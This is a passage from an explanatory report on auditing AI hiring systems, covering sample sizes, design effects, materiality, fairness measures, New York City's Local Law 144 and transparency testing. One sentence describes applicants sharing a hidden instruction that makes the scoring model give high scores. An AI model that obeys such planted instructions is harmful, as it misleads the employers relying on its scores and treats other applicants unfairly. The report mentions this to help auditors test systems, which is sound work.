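Auditors rely heavily on controls when they examine ordinary software. AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021), part of an Australian auditing standard, lists the ability to "consistently apply predefined business rules" among the benefits of IT to a company. If a payroll program calculates overtime correctly once, it will probably do so every time until somebody changes it. The auditor can therefore test the calculation a few times and then examine the company's controls over changes. These controls cover how staff design, program, test and release a change, according to *ASA 315 Appendix 6* (2021).

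Even ordinary software may need repeated tests if its settings can change. The Illinois CPA Society's Insight Magazine describes a control that compares invoices with orders and receipts. If someone can temporarily raise the amount that triggers the check from $50 to $50,000, the auditor may need to test the control at several points in the year.

Training produced the language model's behaviour. Its developers chose the data and the training method, but wrote no rule for when to mention a forklift licence. Good controls over development can show that the company released the model it tested and approved, but they cannot show that the approved model never invents a missing licence. The auditor also has no detailed specification to compare the outputs with. A correct reason for one application is only weak evidence about another with slightly different wording.

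Controls that examine outputs, such as the company's tests before release or a recruiter's review of each reason, therefore help most. As with the controls over the logs, the auditor has to test these controls before relying on them for reasonable assurance. Srivastava proposes measuring how well human reviewers catch errors by planting some among real cases at a realistic workload. The auditor could add 40 false reasons to the recruiters' queue and count how many they catch. The auditor should not rely on the recruiters' review if they cannot block or correct a reason.

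Small tests can make a control look better than the evidence justifies. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a control and 1 of 80 causes harm with it, so the control appears to cut harm by 96%. If the auditor takes the cautious end of the uncertainty range for both harm rates, the evidence supports a reduction of only 59%.

### The arithmetic of clean trials

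If the true rate of false reasons is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 299 trials and no failures, the bound is just under 1%. Srivastava gives 29 trials for a bound below 10% and 2,995 for one below 0.1%, so lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. The same formula gives the 59 items in the accountants' table.

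The bound means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce 299 clean results in a row less than 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

If the auditor finds one false reason among 299, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the test no longer supports the company's claim. The auditor would have needed 473 trials to support "below 1%" with one failure. This can happen even when the company's claim is true, because a system that writes a false reason only once in 1,000 applications has about a 26% chance of producing at least one in 299 trials. A sensible auditor would therefore plan a larger sample and decide in advance how many failures to allow.

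The company may want to dismiss the single failure as an anomaly. ISA (UK) 530 allows auditors to do this only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after they have done extra work and are highly certain that the failure does not represent the rest. If the company corrects the fault, the auditor has to test the new version, preferably on different applications.

### Ten runs of the same application

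The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Running each of 30 test applications ten times does not give an auditor 300 independent trials, because an unusual CV layout that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 paper on language models, explains that outputs from one prompt share its difficulty and topic, so their scores vary together.

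Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which dependence reduces the effective sample size. With *m* runs per application and a correlation of *r* between runs of the same application, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs count as about 55 independent trials.

| Different applications | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound if all are clean |
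|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 150 | 2 | 1.5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 60 | 5 | 3.0 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |

The correction is approximate. If no run fails, the auditor cannot tell from the results whether failures cluster, and has to take the correlation from earlier tests or assume it. The most cautious assumption is that repeated runs add no information, which leaves 30 trials and an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate.

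A design effect of 5.5 is realistic. It makes the margin of error about 2.3 times as wide, because the margin grows with the square root of the design effect. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran each of 15 tasks five times and found that its intervals typically needed to be about 1.5 times as wide as they would have been if every attempt were counted separately. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, cites earlier work in which the corrected standard errors could be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

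Different wording does not make test cases independent either. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, used 600 requests and ran each ten times. The researchers had derived the requests from 60 originals, so they grouped the results by original request when they calculated the margin of error. An auditor who asks a language model for 300 variations on 30 CVs should likewise group the results by original CV.

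The textbook formula for a margin of error is also unreliable for small tests. When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the auditor had proved that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against methods based on this formula for fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that they also fail when questions come in related groups.

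Repeated runs are still useful if the claim is about consistency. In February 2026, NIST published a statistical guide that distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guide, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set even when the evidence does not show a difference on the wider range. Employers care about applications they have not received yet, so the auditor of the scoring system needs to measure accuracy on the wider range. For that purpose, 300 different applications are much better than 30 applications run ten times.

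### What a larger sample cannot fix

Auditors use the term non-sampling risk for the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion for reasons unrelated to the sample, such as using the wrong procedure. For AI, the most common reason may be that the test inputs differ from what the system receives in use. If the company supplies neatly formatted CVs in English, 3,000 trials without an error are little evidence of how the system will handle a photographed CV in Polish. A larger sample of the same kind makes the auditor more certain only about neatly formatted English CVs.

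When the auditor draws the sample also matters. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compares samples of online posts taken before and after a platform's moderation. A sample taken afterwards shows what users see but leaves out the posts the platform has removed. Similarly, if recruiters correct false reasons before sending letters, a sample of drafts measures the model alone, while a sample of sent letters measures the system and the recruiters together.

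The Commission's audit rules for platforms address part of this problem. The sample must represent the whole audit period, and its design should account for changes to the service, personalisation and, where appropriate, particular groups such as minors. For the scoring system, the auditor would want applications from every employer and from before and after each update. Dividing the sample this way leaves few cases in the smaller groups, a particular problem for fairness tests.

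Testing for rare, severe failures takes far more trials. To support a claim that the system reveals another applicant's illness in fewer than one in 100,000 rejections, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean, independent trials. If a person took two minutes to check each reason, that would take 10,000 hours. If the system rejected 500,000 applicants a year, even 2,995 clean trials would be consistent with failures in 500 of those rejections.

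Sampling also assumes that the failure rate exists independently of the test, but an adversary can change that rate. Applicants might discover a hidden instruction that always produces a high score and share it online, so that a fault absent from last month's sample appears in thousands of applications. Srivastava notes that attackers respond to the system and its controls, so results hold only for the version and the amount of effort tested. An auditor can report that three specialists spent two weeks trying to manipulate the scores and failed. That is useful evidence, but the auditor cannot convert it into a failure rate for future applications.

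NIST has tried to widen the range of evidence through its ARIA programme. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme combines model tests with red teaming and field tests in which people use the system in realistic conditions. Field tests may reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a sample.

### When one error matters more than the rate

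Materiality concerns errors in what the company reports, such as stating that 0.8% of reasons are false when the true rate is 2%. A failure by the system is therefore not automatically a misstatement by the company. If the company claims that fewer than 1% of reasons are false, an occasional false reason is consistent with that claim.

That approach works badly when some errors are much more serious than others. If a system revealed an applicant's illness once in 100,000 cases, the 1% claim would still be true, but most employers would want to know. ISAE 3000 allows for this. Under the standard, an omission can be a misstatement, and the auditor must consider qualitative factors, including the number of people affected and whether an error breaks the law.

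However, under the standard, auditors judge materiality by the common needs of the intended users and do not ordinarily consider the effects on particular users. If employers are the only intended users, serious harm to one applicant matters to the opinion only if it could influence the employers' decisions. Naming applicants as intended users would make their decisions count too, but few companies are likely to do this voluntarily.

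Averages can also hide the difference between frequent small errors and rare severe ones. Srivastava calculates expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm, and the severity of the harm. An error that always costs €1 and occurs in 1% of cases has the same expected loss, one cent per case, as an error that always costs €1,000 and occurs once in 100,000 cases. Srivastava therefore requires a separate scenario for severe harm and does not let a low average justify a prohibited outcome.

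The auditor could ask the company to divide its claim in the same way. For minor mistakes, the company could reasonably claim a maximum rate. For disclosure of medical information, it could claim that the language model has no access to other applicants' files. No number of trials without a disclosure would prove that disclosure never happens, but the auditor can inspect an access restriction outside the model and try to break it.

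Variable outputs raise another question about materiality. Suppose repeated runs on the same applicants give impact ratios between 0.78 and 0.83. A claim about decisions made from January to June can still be exact because the logs record the scores the employers used. But a claim that version 3.1 "achieves at least 0.80" is ambiguous unless the criteria specify whether the average must reach 0.80, or perhaps 95% of runs. Whether an error is material also depends on how close the result is to the limit. A calculation error of 0.02 probably does not matter to an employer if the reported ratio is 0.90, but it could reverse the conclusion if the ratio is 0.81.

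More serious consequences of error also justify more work. ISAE 3000 says users generally need greater assurance when a wrong conclusion would hurt them more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes the AI Assurance Levels for leading AI companies, accepts lower levels when an audit error would be less severe. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the second level and above call for auditors to have deep access for months and to examine governance and security as well as systems. The amount of work at these levels therefore can't be expressed as a number of tests alone.

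### How long an opinion stays useful

The release of version 3.2 in July makes an opinion on January to June less useful, but not false. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to respond to facts discovered after the report date that might have changed the report if known at the time. The auditor therefore has to respond if someone discovers in August that the logs for March were incomplete, but does not have to respond to the July release.

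The company can test a model update before release, but a changed prompt is easier to overlook. Someone may add "keep the reason under 20 words" to the model's instructions and treat it as a wording change, although the shorter reasons may be false more often. Drift, a gradual change in the inputs or the setting, can happen without the company doing anything. Applicants may start using AI to write their CVs, or employers may begin to hire drivers as well as warehouse staff.

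Srivastava proposes attaching a list of dependencies and a review date to each piece of evidence. When a dependency changes, its importance to the evidence and the size of the change determine what happens next.

| Importance of the changed part to the evidence | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence is invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
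| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A major model update would invalidate the test of false reasons, but could leave a test of who can delete logs unaffected. This is more practical than repeating the whole audit after every change. However, the size of a change is hard to judge, since a one-line edit to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. The proposal also does not account for the combined effect of many small changes, and an auditor cannot detect drift from a list of changes.

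Periodic retesting, such as AIUC-1's quarterly tests, limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. But frequent testing also gives a company more chances to pass by luck. If the true rate of false reasons is 1%, a test of 299 applications has about a 5% chance of finding none. Over 12 monthly tests, the chance of at least one such clean result is about 46%. A company that published only its best month could mislead employers, so the auditor should fix the schedule in advance and report every result.

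Continuous monitoring can detect problems sooner, but somebody has to recognise the failures. Suppose staff check 50 reasons a week and investigate whenever they find a false one. If the rate of false reasons rises to 2%, they have a 64% chance of noticing in the first week. If the rate is an acceptable 0.5%, they will still start an investigation in about 22% of weeks. Checking more reasons and requiring more false ones before investigating would reduce the false alarms without making real problems harder to detect, but it would take more staff time.

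Internal auditors already run frequent automated checks on IT controls. ISACA's *Automating IT General Control Audits* describes a small team that was responsible for more than 300 entities and took over two years to complete an audit cycle. The team automated its tests so that it could run them continuously or periodically. This success may not transfer to AI outputs, because checking who has access to a database is much easier to automate than deciding whether a reason is false.

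The company's own monitoring is a control, not an independent opinion. An auditor could test it by planting false reasons and measuring how long staff take to find them. For the scoring system, it would probably be most useful for the auditor to give a dated opinion on the test results and an opinion on the monitoring, and to state which changes require a retest. ISAE 3000 would allow this, but it does not list an expiry date among the minimum contents of a report.

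### What professional guidance leaves open

Accountants have settled methods for planning a sample of independent items such as invoices. For audits of EU funds, the European Commission has put ready-made sampling methods into law. The Commission's rules for platform audits require the auditor to justify the sample size and suggest stating a margin of error, but they do not specify how many tests to run or how to count repeated runs of the same test.

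Brown's May 2026 list of unsettled questions included how many outputs make a sufficient sample and what materiality means for uncertain systems. Statisticians have largely answered the narrower question of how to handle repeated runs, but auditing standards have not yet adopted the answer. NIST has drafted practices for automated tests of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes these practices as voluntary.

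Banking has some of the most mature rules for checking models, including independent validation and ongoing monitoring. But Srivastava reports that the guidance US regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. An auditor could borrow its methods for the part of the system that calculates scores, but the guidance does not cover the language model that writes the reasons.

Guidance on timing is the least developed. NIST's *New Report* of March 2026, on monitoring AI systems in use, lists as open questions how often to monitor them and how monitoring relates to auditing. It also found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools.

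The IAASB or a national body could settle the statistical part fairly quickly by requiring every report that relies on sampled outputs to state the number of different inputs, the number of runs per input, the assumed correlation and the resulting upper bound. Rules on severe errors and expiry dates would take longer, because they depend on how much risk employers and applicants should have to accept.

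## How can an auditor test whether a system is fair?

With a large enough sample, an auditor can measure the scoring system's impact ratio precisely, but that may be the wrong measure of fairness. Researchers have proposed several measures, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. The auditor's choice of measure before testing can therefore determine the opinion.

### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

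Most measures of fairness compare groups, such as men and women. Selection-rate parity, also called statistical or demographic parity, means that the same share of each group reaches the cut-off. The impact ratio measures how close a system comes to parity, with 1.00 meaning exact parity. An auditor needs only the logs and each applicant's group to calculate this ratio.

Error rates also depend on who would have done the job well. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the system rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it passes. Groups have equal error rates if each of these rates is the same for every group.

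Scores are calibrated across groups if, among applicants with any given score, such as 70, the same proportion of men and women would do the job well. Predictive parity looks only at applicants who reach the cut-off, and requires that the same proportion of them in each group would do the job well. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because one group's passing scores may cluster just above the cut-off while another's are spread higher.

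### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova studied a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova analyzed data on 6,150 defendants and showed that both sides' figures were correct, and that the gap in error rates resulted from the equal accuracy Northpointe was defending.

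The explanation is an identity that holds for any system that sorts people into two classes:

> FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the scoring system, the terms mean the following:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who would do the job well.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of passed applicants who would do the job well. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in each group.
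- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Of 1,000 applicants in group A, 500 are suitable and the system passes 400 of them. Those 400 must be 80% of everyone who passes, so the system also passes 100 of the 500 unsuitable applicants, a false positive rate of 20%. Of 1,000 applicants in group B, the system passes 240 of the 300 who are suitable and 60 of the 700 who are unsuitable, a false positive rate of about 8.6%. No redesign of the system can make the two false positive rates equal unless the base rates, PPV or FNR change.

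The next table compares this system with two others, one with equal error rates and one with equal selection rates. Each group still has 1,000 applicants.

| Equal in both groups | Applicants passed (A / B) | FNR (A / B) | FPR (A / B) | PPV (A / B) | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 500 / 300 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 8.6% | 80% / 80% | 0.60 |
| Both error rates | 500 / 380 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 63% | 0.76 |
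| Selection rates | 500 / 500 | 20% / 10% | 20% / 33% | 80% / 54% | 1.00 |

A company and a critic could disagree about whether any of these systems is fair by using different measures of fairness. These measures conflict unless the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes, and neither is likely. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a system with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

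Chouldechova cites work by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that calibration, too, conflicts with a requirement that people with the same outcome receive the same average score across groups.

### Choosing a measure before the audit

Because the fairness measures conflict, the company has to choose one and justify the choice before the auditor sees the results. Otherwise it could calculate ten measures and claim fairness on the two that came out well. The auditor should ask for the company's reasons in writing and consider whether the choice meets the neutrality test in ISAE 3000.

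An auditor can start with the harm each kind of error causes. A false positive may send a defendant to prison. In hiring, a false positive mostly wastes an interview for the employer, whereas a false negative denies a suitable applicant the chance of a job. That is one reason to compare false negative rates between groups in hiring, but the auditor cannot measure them directly because there is no data on how rejected applicants would have performed.

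Selection rates avoid that difficulty, and Chouldechova considers them well suited to employment, where the law may require or encourage equal proportions. But a company can equalise them without treating people well. It could choose carefully among men and pick women at random at the same rate, and the impact ratio would be 1.00. A gap in selection rates also does not show its cause. If the job requires a forklift licence and fewer women have one, the company may be able to justify the gap.

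For the scoring system, it is probably best to use the impact ratio as the main criterion and to require an explanation, with evidence, for any ratio below the agreed limit. Once employers have rated the people they hired, the auditor could also compare PPV across groups. That comparison also needs care, because a supervisor who underrates women would make a fair system look too generous to them.

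### What opinion fits an impact ratio of 0.75?

Suppose one employer's logs show that 200 of 1,000 men and 15 of 100 women reached the cut-off. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio is 0.75. This is below the four-fifths line of 0.80, but if one more woman had reached the cut-off, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of such a ratio on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the logarithm is

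> √(1/15 − 1/100 + 1/200 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.246

To get a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies and divides 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.246), or about 1.62. The interval runs from about 0.46 to 1.22. The data are compatible with both a system that passes women at half the rate of men and one that slightly favours women.

The right opinion depends on the wording of the claim. If the company claims that the ratio for these decisions was at least 0.80, the claim is false, and there is no sampling error to consider. The auditor could not give a clean opinion unless a shortfall of one applicant was immaterial, which is hard to argue when the claim is about a threshold. If the company claims that the *system* achieves at least 0.80 for applicants of this kind, the data neither support nor refute the claim. An auditor asked for reasonable assurance would have to find more evidence or decline to give a conclusion.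 Limited assurance would also be difficult, because the auditor could hardly report that nothing had come to their attention to cast doubt on the claim.

More applicants would help, but possibly not enough. If the selection rates stayed at 20% and 15%, the auditor would need about 450 men and 450 women to show that the gap was more than chance, and about 8,900 of each to show that the true ratio was below 0.80.

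With many applicants, an auditor can detect a difference that is too small to fail the four-fifths test. In the warehouse example from the beginning, 1,500 of 5,000 men and 1,080 of 4,000 women passed, a ratio of 0.90 with an interval from about 0.84 to 0.96. The system meets the four-fifths threshold comfortably, although it almost certainly selects women less often. Reporting only "0.80 met" would hide that difference, so it would be better to publish the number of applicants, the ratio and the interval.

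*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the four-fifths rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, so an auditor's opinion that a system meets the rule does not cover whether the system is lawful.

### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its implementing rule allow an employer to use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants living in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

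The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer. The audit must include impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor bases the ratios on a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The median is a poor substitute for the cut-off that an employer uses. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top tenth, which is 150 men and 50 women. The impact ratio is 1.00 when calculated from scoring rates and 0.33 when calculated from interview rates.

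The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.30 meets the audit requirement once the employer publishes the figure. The law also does not cover age or disability, or require auditors to compare error rates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

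Vendors can pool data from several employers for an audit. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling is practical for small employers, but it can hide a disparity at a single employer. For example, if twelve employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women, eleven might pass 30 of each while the twelfth passes 30 men and 15 women. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is then 0.50 at the twelfth employer but 0.96 in the pooled data, and all twelve can publish the pooled ratio.

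The rule allows an auditor to use test data if there is not enough real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but it does not specify how many applicants would be enough. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the published reports relied on test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not measure how the tool treats real people.

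### How employers and the city applied the law

In late 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to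 them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire graduates of one university, so other parts of the labour market may differ.

The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. This may be because employers with bad results did not publish them. A low ratio could help someone suing for discrimination, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law than to supply that evidence.

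Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This figure isn't directly comparable with nine in 386 because the two measure different things. An audit that covers every combination of sex and race can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio puts it among the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

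Auditors also disagreed about how to calculate the ratios. The law requires them to divide each group's rate by that of the most successful group, so no ratio should exceed 1.00, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Gerchick and colleagues attribute most of these to different views about which groups could serve as the comparison. Holistic AI, which also audited Wikipedia, produced 20% of the reports, and Brown's firm BABL AI produced 16%.

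In a December 2025 review covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department.

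The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how employers published the results. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources. The city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

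New York's law got auditors to calculate a common measure, which the platform audits in the EU did not achieve. But the common measure did little good where the data were poor or nobody checked the work.

### Missing data and small groups

Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity. In the study by Gerchick and colleagues, 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and in several audits most applicants were missing from the calculations.

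The researchers estimated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

> selected/(applied + x) and (selected + x)/(applied + x)

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and failed, and the upper figure assumes that they all belong to it and passed. Suppose the warehouse data also include 600 people of unknown sex. The rate for women could then be anywhere from 1,080/4,600 to 1,680/4,600, or 23.5% to 36.5%. Dividing by the men's rate of 30% gives an impact ratio between 0.78 and 1.22, instead of a single value of 0.90.

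By this method, which rests on an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.80. When the researchers assumed instead that applicants whose group was unknown resembled the others in their mix of groups, the share fell to 28%.

An auditor with the logs can do better, because the logs show how many of the applicants whose sex is unknown passed. Suppose 150 of the 600 did. In the worst case, those 150 were all men, the 450 who failed were all women, and the ratio would be 0.76. The researchers' method gives a higher ratio because it leaves the men's rate unchanged. A range that includes 0.80 does not prove the company's claim is wrong, but the auditor should publish the range and find out why the data are missing. For example, one employer may have stopped asking about sex in March.

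Combining characteristics creates the opposite problem, because the groups become very small. Auditors still need to do it, since a system can treat women and Asian applicants reasonably well on average but treat Asian women badly. In an example in the city's rule with 168 applicants, the ratio is 0.82 for women, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. But only 12 of the applicants are Asian women, and three of them scored above the median. If two more of the 12 had done so, their ratio would have been 0.56.

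The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, a group of four people is more than 2%, so the auditor must include its ratio, but in an audit of 100,000 applicants the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900. A minimum number of applicants would make more sense than a minimum percentage.

Dividing each group's selection rate by the highest one makes small groups look even worse. Among 14 small groups, the highest rate is probably due partly to chance, and every other group is compared with it. An auditor could instead compare groups with the overall selection rate or with a large group, and collect data over a longer period before drawing conclusions about the smallest groups. The auditor should still look more closely at individual cases when a small group shows a serious gap.

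### Proxies

A system can discriminate by sex even if it never receives that information, because other inputs, called proxies, can stand in for it. A career break or a vocational qualification may be a proxy for sex. The *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* from Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, rejects the argument that a system cannot discriminate by sex if sex is not an input.

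An auditor can look for proxies by training a second model to predict each applicant's sex from the scoring system's inputs. If it predicts well, the inputs still contain information about sex, although the scoring system may not be using it. The auditor can then remove the suspicious inputs, retrain or rerun the system, and compare the results. If leaving out career breaks raised the impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.91 and hardly changed how well the scores predicted performance, the company would have trouble defending the use of career breaks in scoring.

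Riksrevisjonen also describes a counterfactual test, in which the auditor changes one characteristic and checks whether the result changes. If applied carelessly, the test would miss proxies, because changing the field for sex cannot change a score if the system does not read that field. To catch them, the auditor would have to change everything in the CV that tends to differ between men and women, and it is often unclear what that includes.

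Finding a proxy does not show that using it is unlawful. A forklift licence, for example, may be much more common among men and still be necessary for the job. According to its summary, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), the Dutch human rights institute asked TU Eindhoven whether quantitative fairness methods are enough to test for discrimination in the legal sense. TU Eindhoven's study, *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), notes that the Netherlands has several official frameworks on the subject, but that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure of the limits of these methods.

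### The Dutch guideline on profiling

In June 2026, the Dutch standards body NEN published NTA 8047, a guideline intended to turn these choices into a procedure. It is for public bodies that use algorithms to decide whom to check, investigate or support, for example when looking for benefit fraud. According to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026), it describes a method for investigating indirect discrimination and covers systems that fall outside the EU's AI Act, such as sets of fixed rules. The scoring system is outside the guideline's scope, but an auditor could borrow the approach.

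TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026) describes the guideline as a 65-page document that an organisation can use much like a checklist. The steps cover the algorithm's purpose and context, data and assumptions, testing and monitoring, and transparency and accountability. Thirty-five organisations took part in the work. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, helped write the guideline and offers paid or other support in using it.

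Demographic parity is one of the minimum requirements. If 10% of the population has a migration background, roughly 10% of the people the algorithm selects should have one too. An organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or change its approach.

The result of a fairness test depends on which population the organisation compares the selected group with. Suppose a city's algorithm selects 1,000 benefit recipients for checks, and 160 of them have a migration background. If people with a migration background make up 10% of the city's population, they are about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as other residents. But if they make up 16% of benefit recipients, the algorithm selects them at the same rate as other recipients. An auditor would need to settle which population to use before calculating anything.

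The guideline's main advantage over New York's law is that an organisation must act on a poor result. Its procedure also suits ISAE 3000 fairly well, because an auditor can check whether the organisation made the comparison correctly and whether evidence supports its justification. However, the guideline is voluntary, and TNO stresses that it does not guarantee non-discrimination. The Dutch interior ministry plans to pilot it, so there is no evidence yet that organisations will accept unwelcome results instead of writing better justifications.

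### Language models without selection rates

None of these measures applies directly to a system that only writes text. Suppose the company adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about pay, shifts and required licences. The chatbot selects nobody, so it has no selection rate. New York's law would probably not cover it either, because the law applies to tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation.

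The chatbot could still put some applicants at a disadvantage by giving them worse answers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) addresses this kind of harm, where the quality of a chatbot's service depends on the user's dialect. Here the auditor examines whose questions get correct and useful answers, rather than who gets selected.

An auditor could use a paired test to check whether the chatbot serves dialect speakers worse. The auditor would write 300 questions in standard English, ask fluent speakers to rewrite each in another dialect without changing its meaning, and put both versions to the chatbot. Graders who cannot see the questions' wording would compare the answers with the employer's actual terms. Suppose that in 24 pairs only the dialect version gets a wrong answer, and in nine pairs only the standard version does. If dialect made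 no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. The chatbot therefore probably does serve dialect speakers worse, with an error rate about five percentage points higher.

The result would cover only that dialect, those questions and that version of the chatbot. It would not show whether the chatbot is ruder to some applicants, discourages women from applying for night shifts, or refuses more questions from people with foreign names. Each of these needs its own definition of a bad answer, and graders may disagree about tone far more than about pay. The auditor would also need a separate basis for deciding how large a gap is acceptable, because the four-fifths rule concerns selection rates. If the chatbot answered 95% of one group's questions correctly and 80% of another's, the ratio would be 0.84 and would pass a four-fifths test, although the second group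 would receive wrong answers four times as often.

An auditor could reasonably give an opinion that a chatbot answers questions about pay with equal accuracy in two named dialects, within a stated margin. No set of tests could support a claim that the chatbot is "unbiased", because that claim covers too many possible conversations and harms.

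## How can an auditor test whether a system is transparent?

A company that calls its scoring system transparent or explainable may mean that it has disclosed the information a law or standard requires, that applicants understand what it tells them, or that the reason it gives for a rejection is what lowered the score. One of these can be true when the others are false. The company might publish a complete list of inputs that no applicant can follow, or send a clear letter whose stated reason had nothing to do with the score.

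### Disclosure and comprehension

Ordinary audit procedures are suited to testing claims about disclosure. The auditor takes a list of required items, from a law or from a taxonomy such as ISO/IEC 12792, checks that the company has published each one, and compares the published text with the company's records. If the notice to applicants lists 14 inputs, the auditor can check the code of version 3.1 for inputs missing from the list. EY did something similar when it compared YouTube's description of its recommender system with the code.

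Vague requirements make transparency harder to test. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how platforms defined the "main parameters" that EU law requires them to disclose. Snap defined them as the primary factors that determine the output, and TikTok as "broad categories of signals". Under TikTok's definition, an auditor could approve a description that tells users very little.

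Inspecting the text cannot establish whether people understand it. The same EU law requires "plain and intelligible language", which Pinterest defined as having no acronyms or technical terms and Snap defined as straightforward vocabulary that is easy to understand. Checking a page for acronyms doesn't show whether anyone understood it, and neither do FTI's readability tests of X's terms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that platforms regularly test new designs on users, and asks whether the auditors looked at any of those results.

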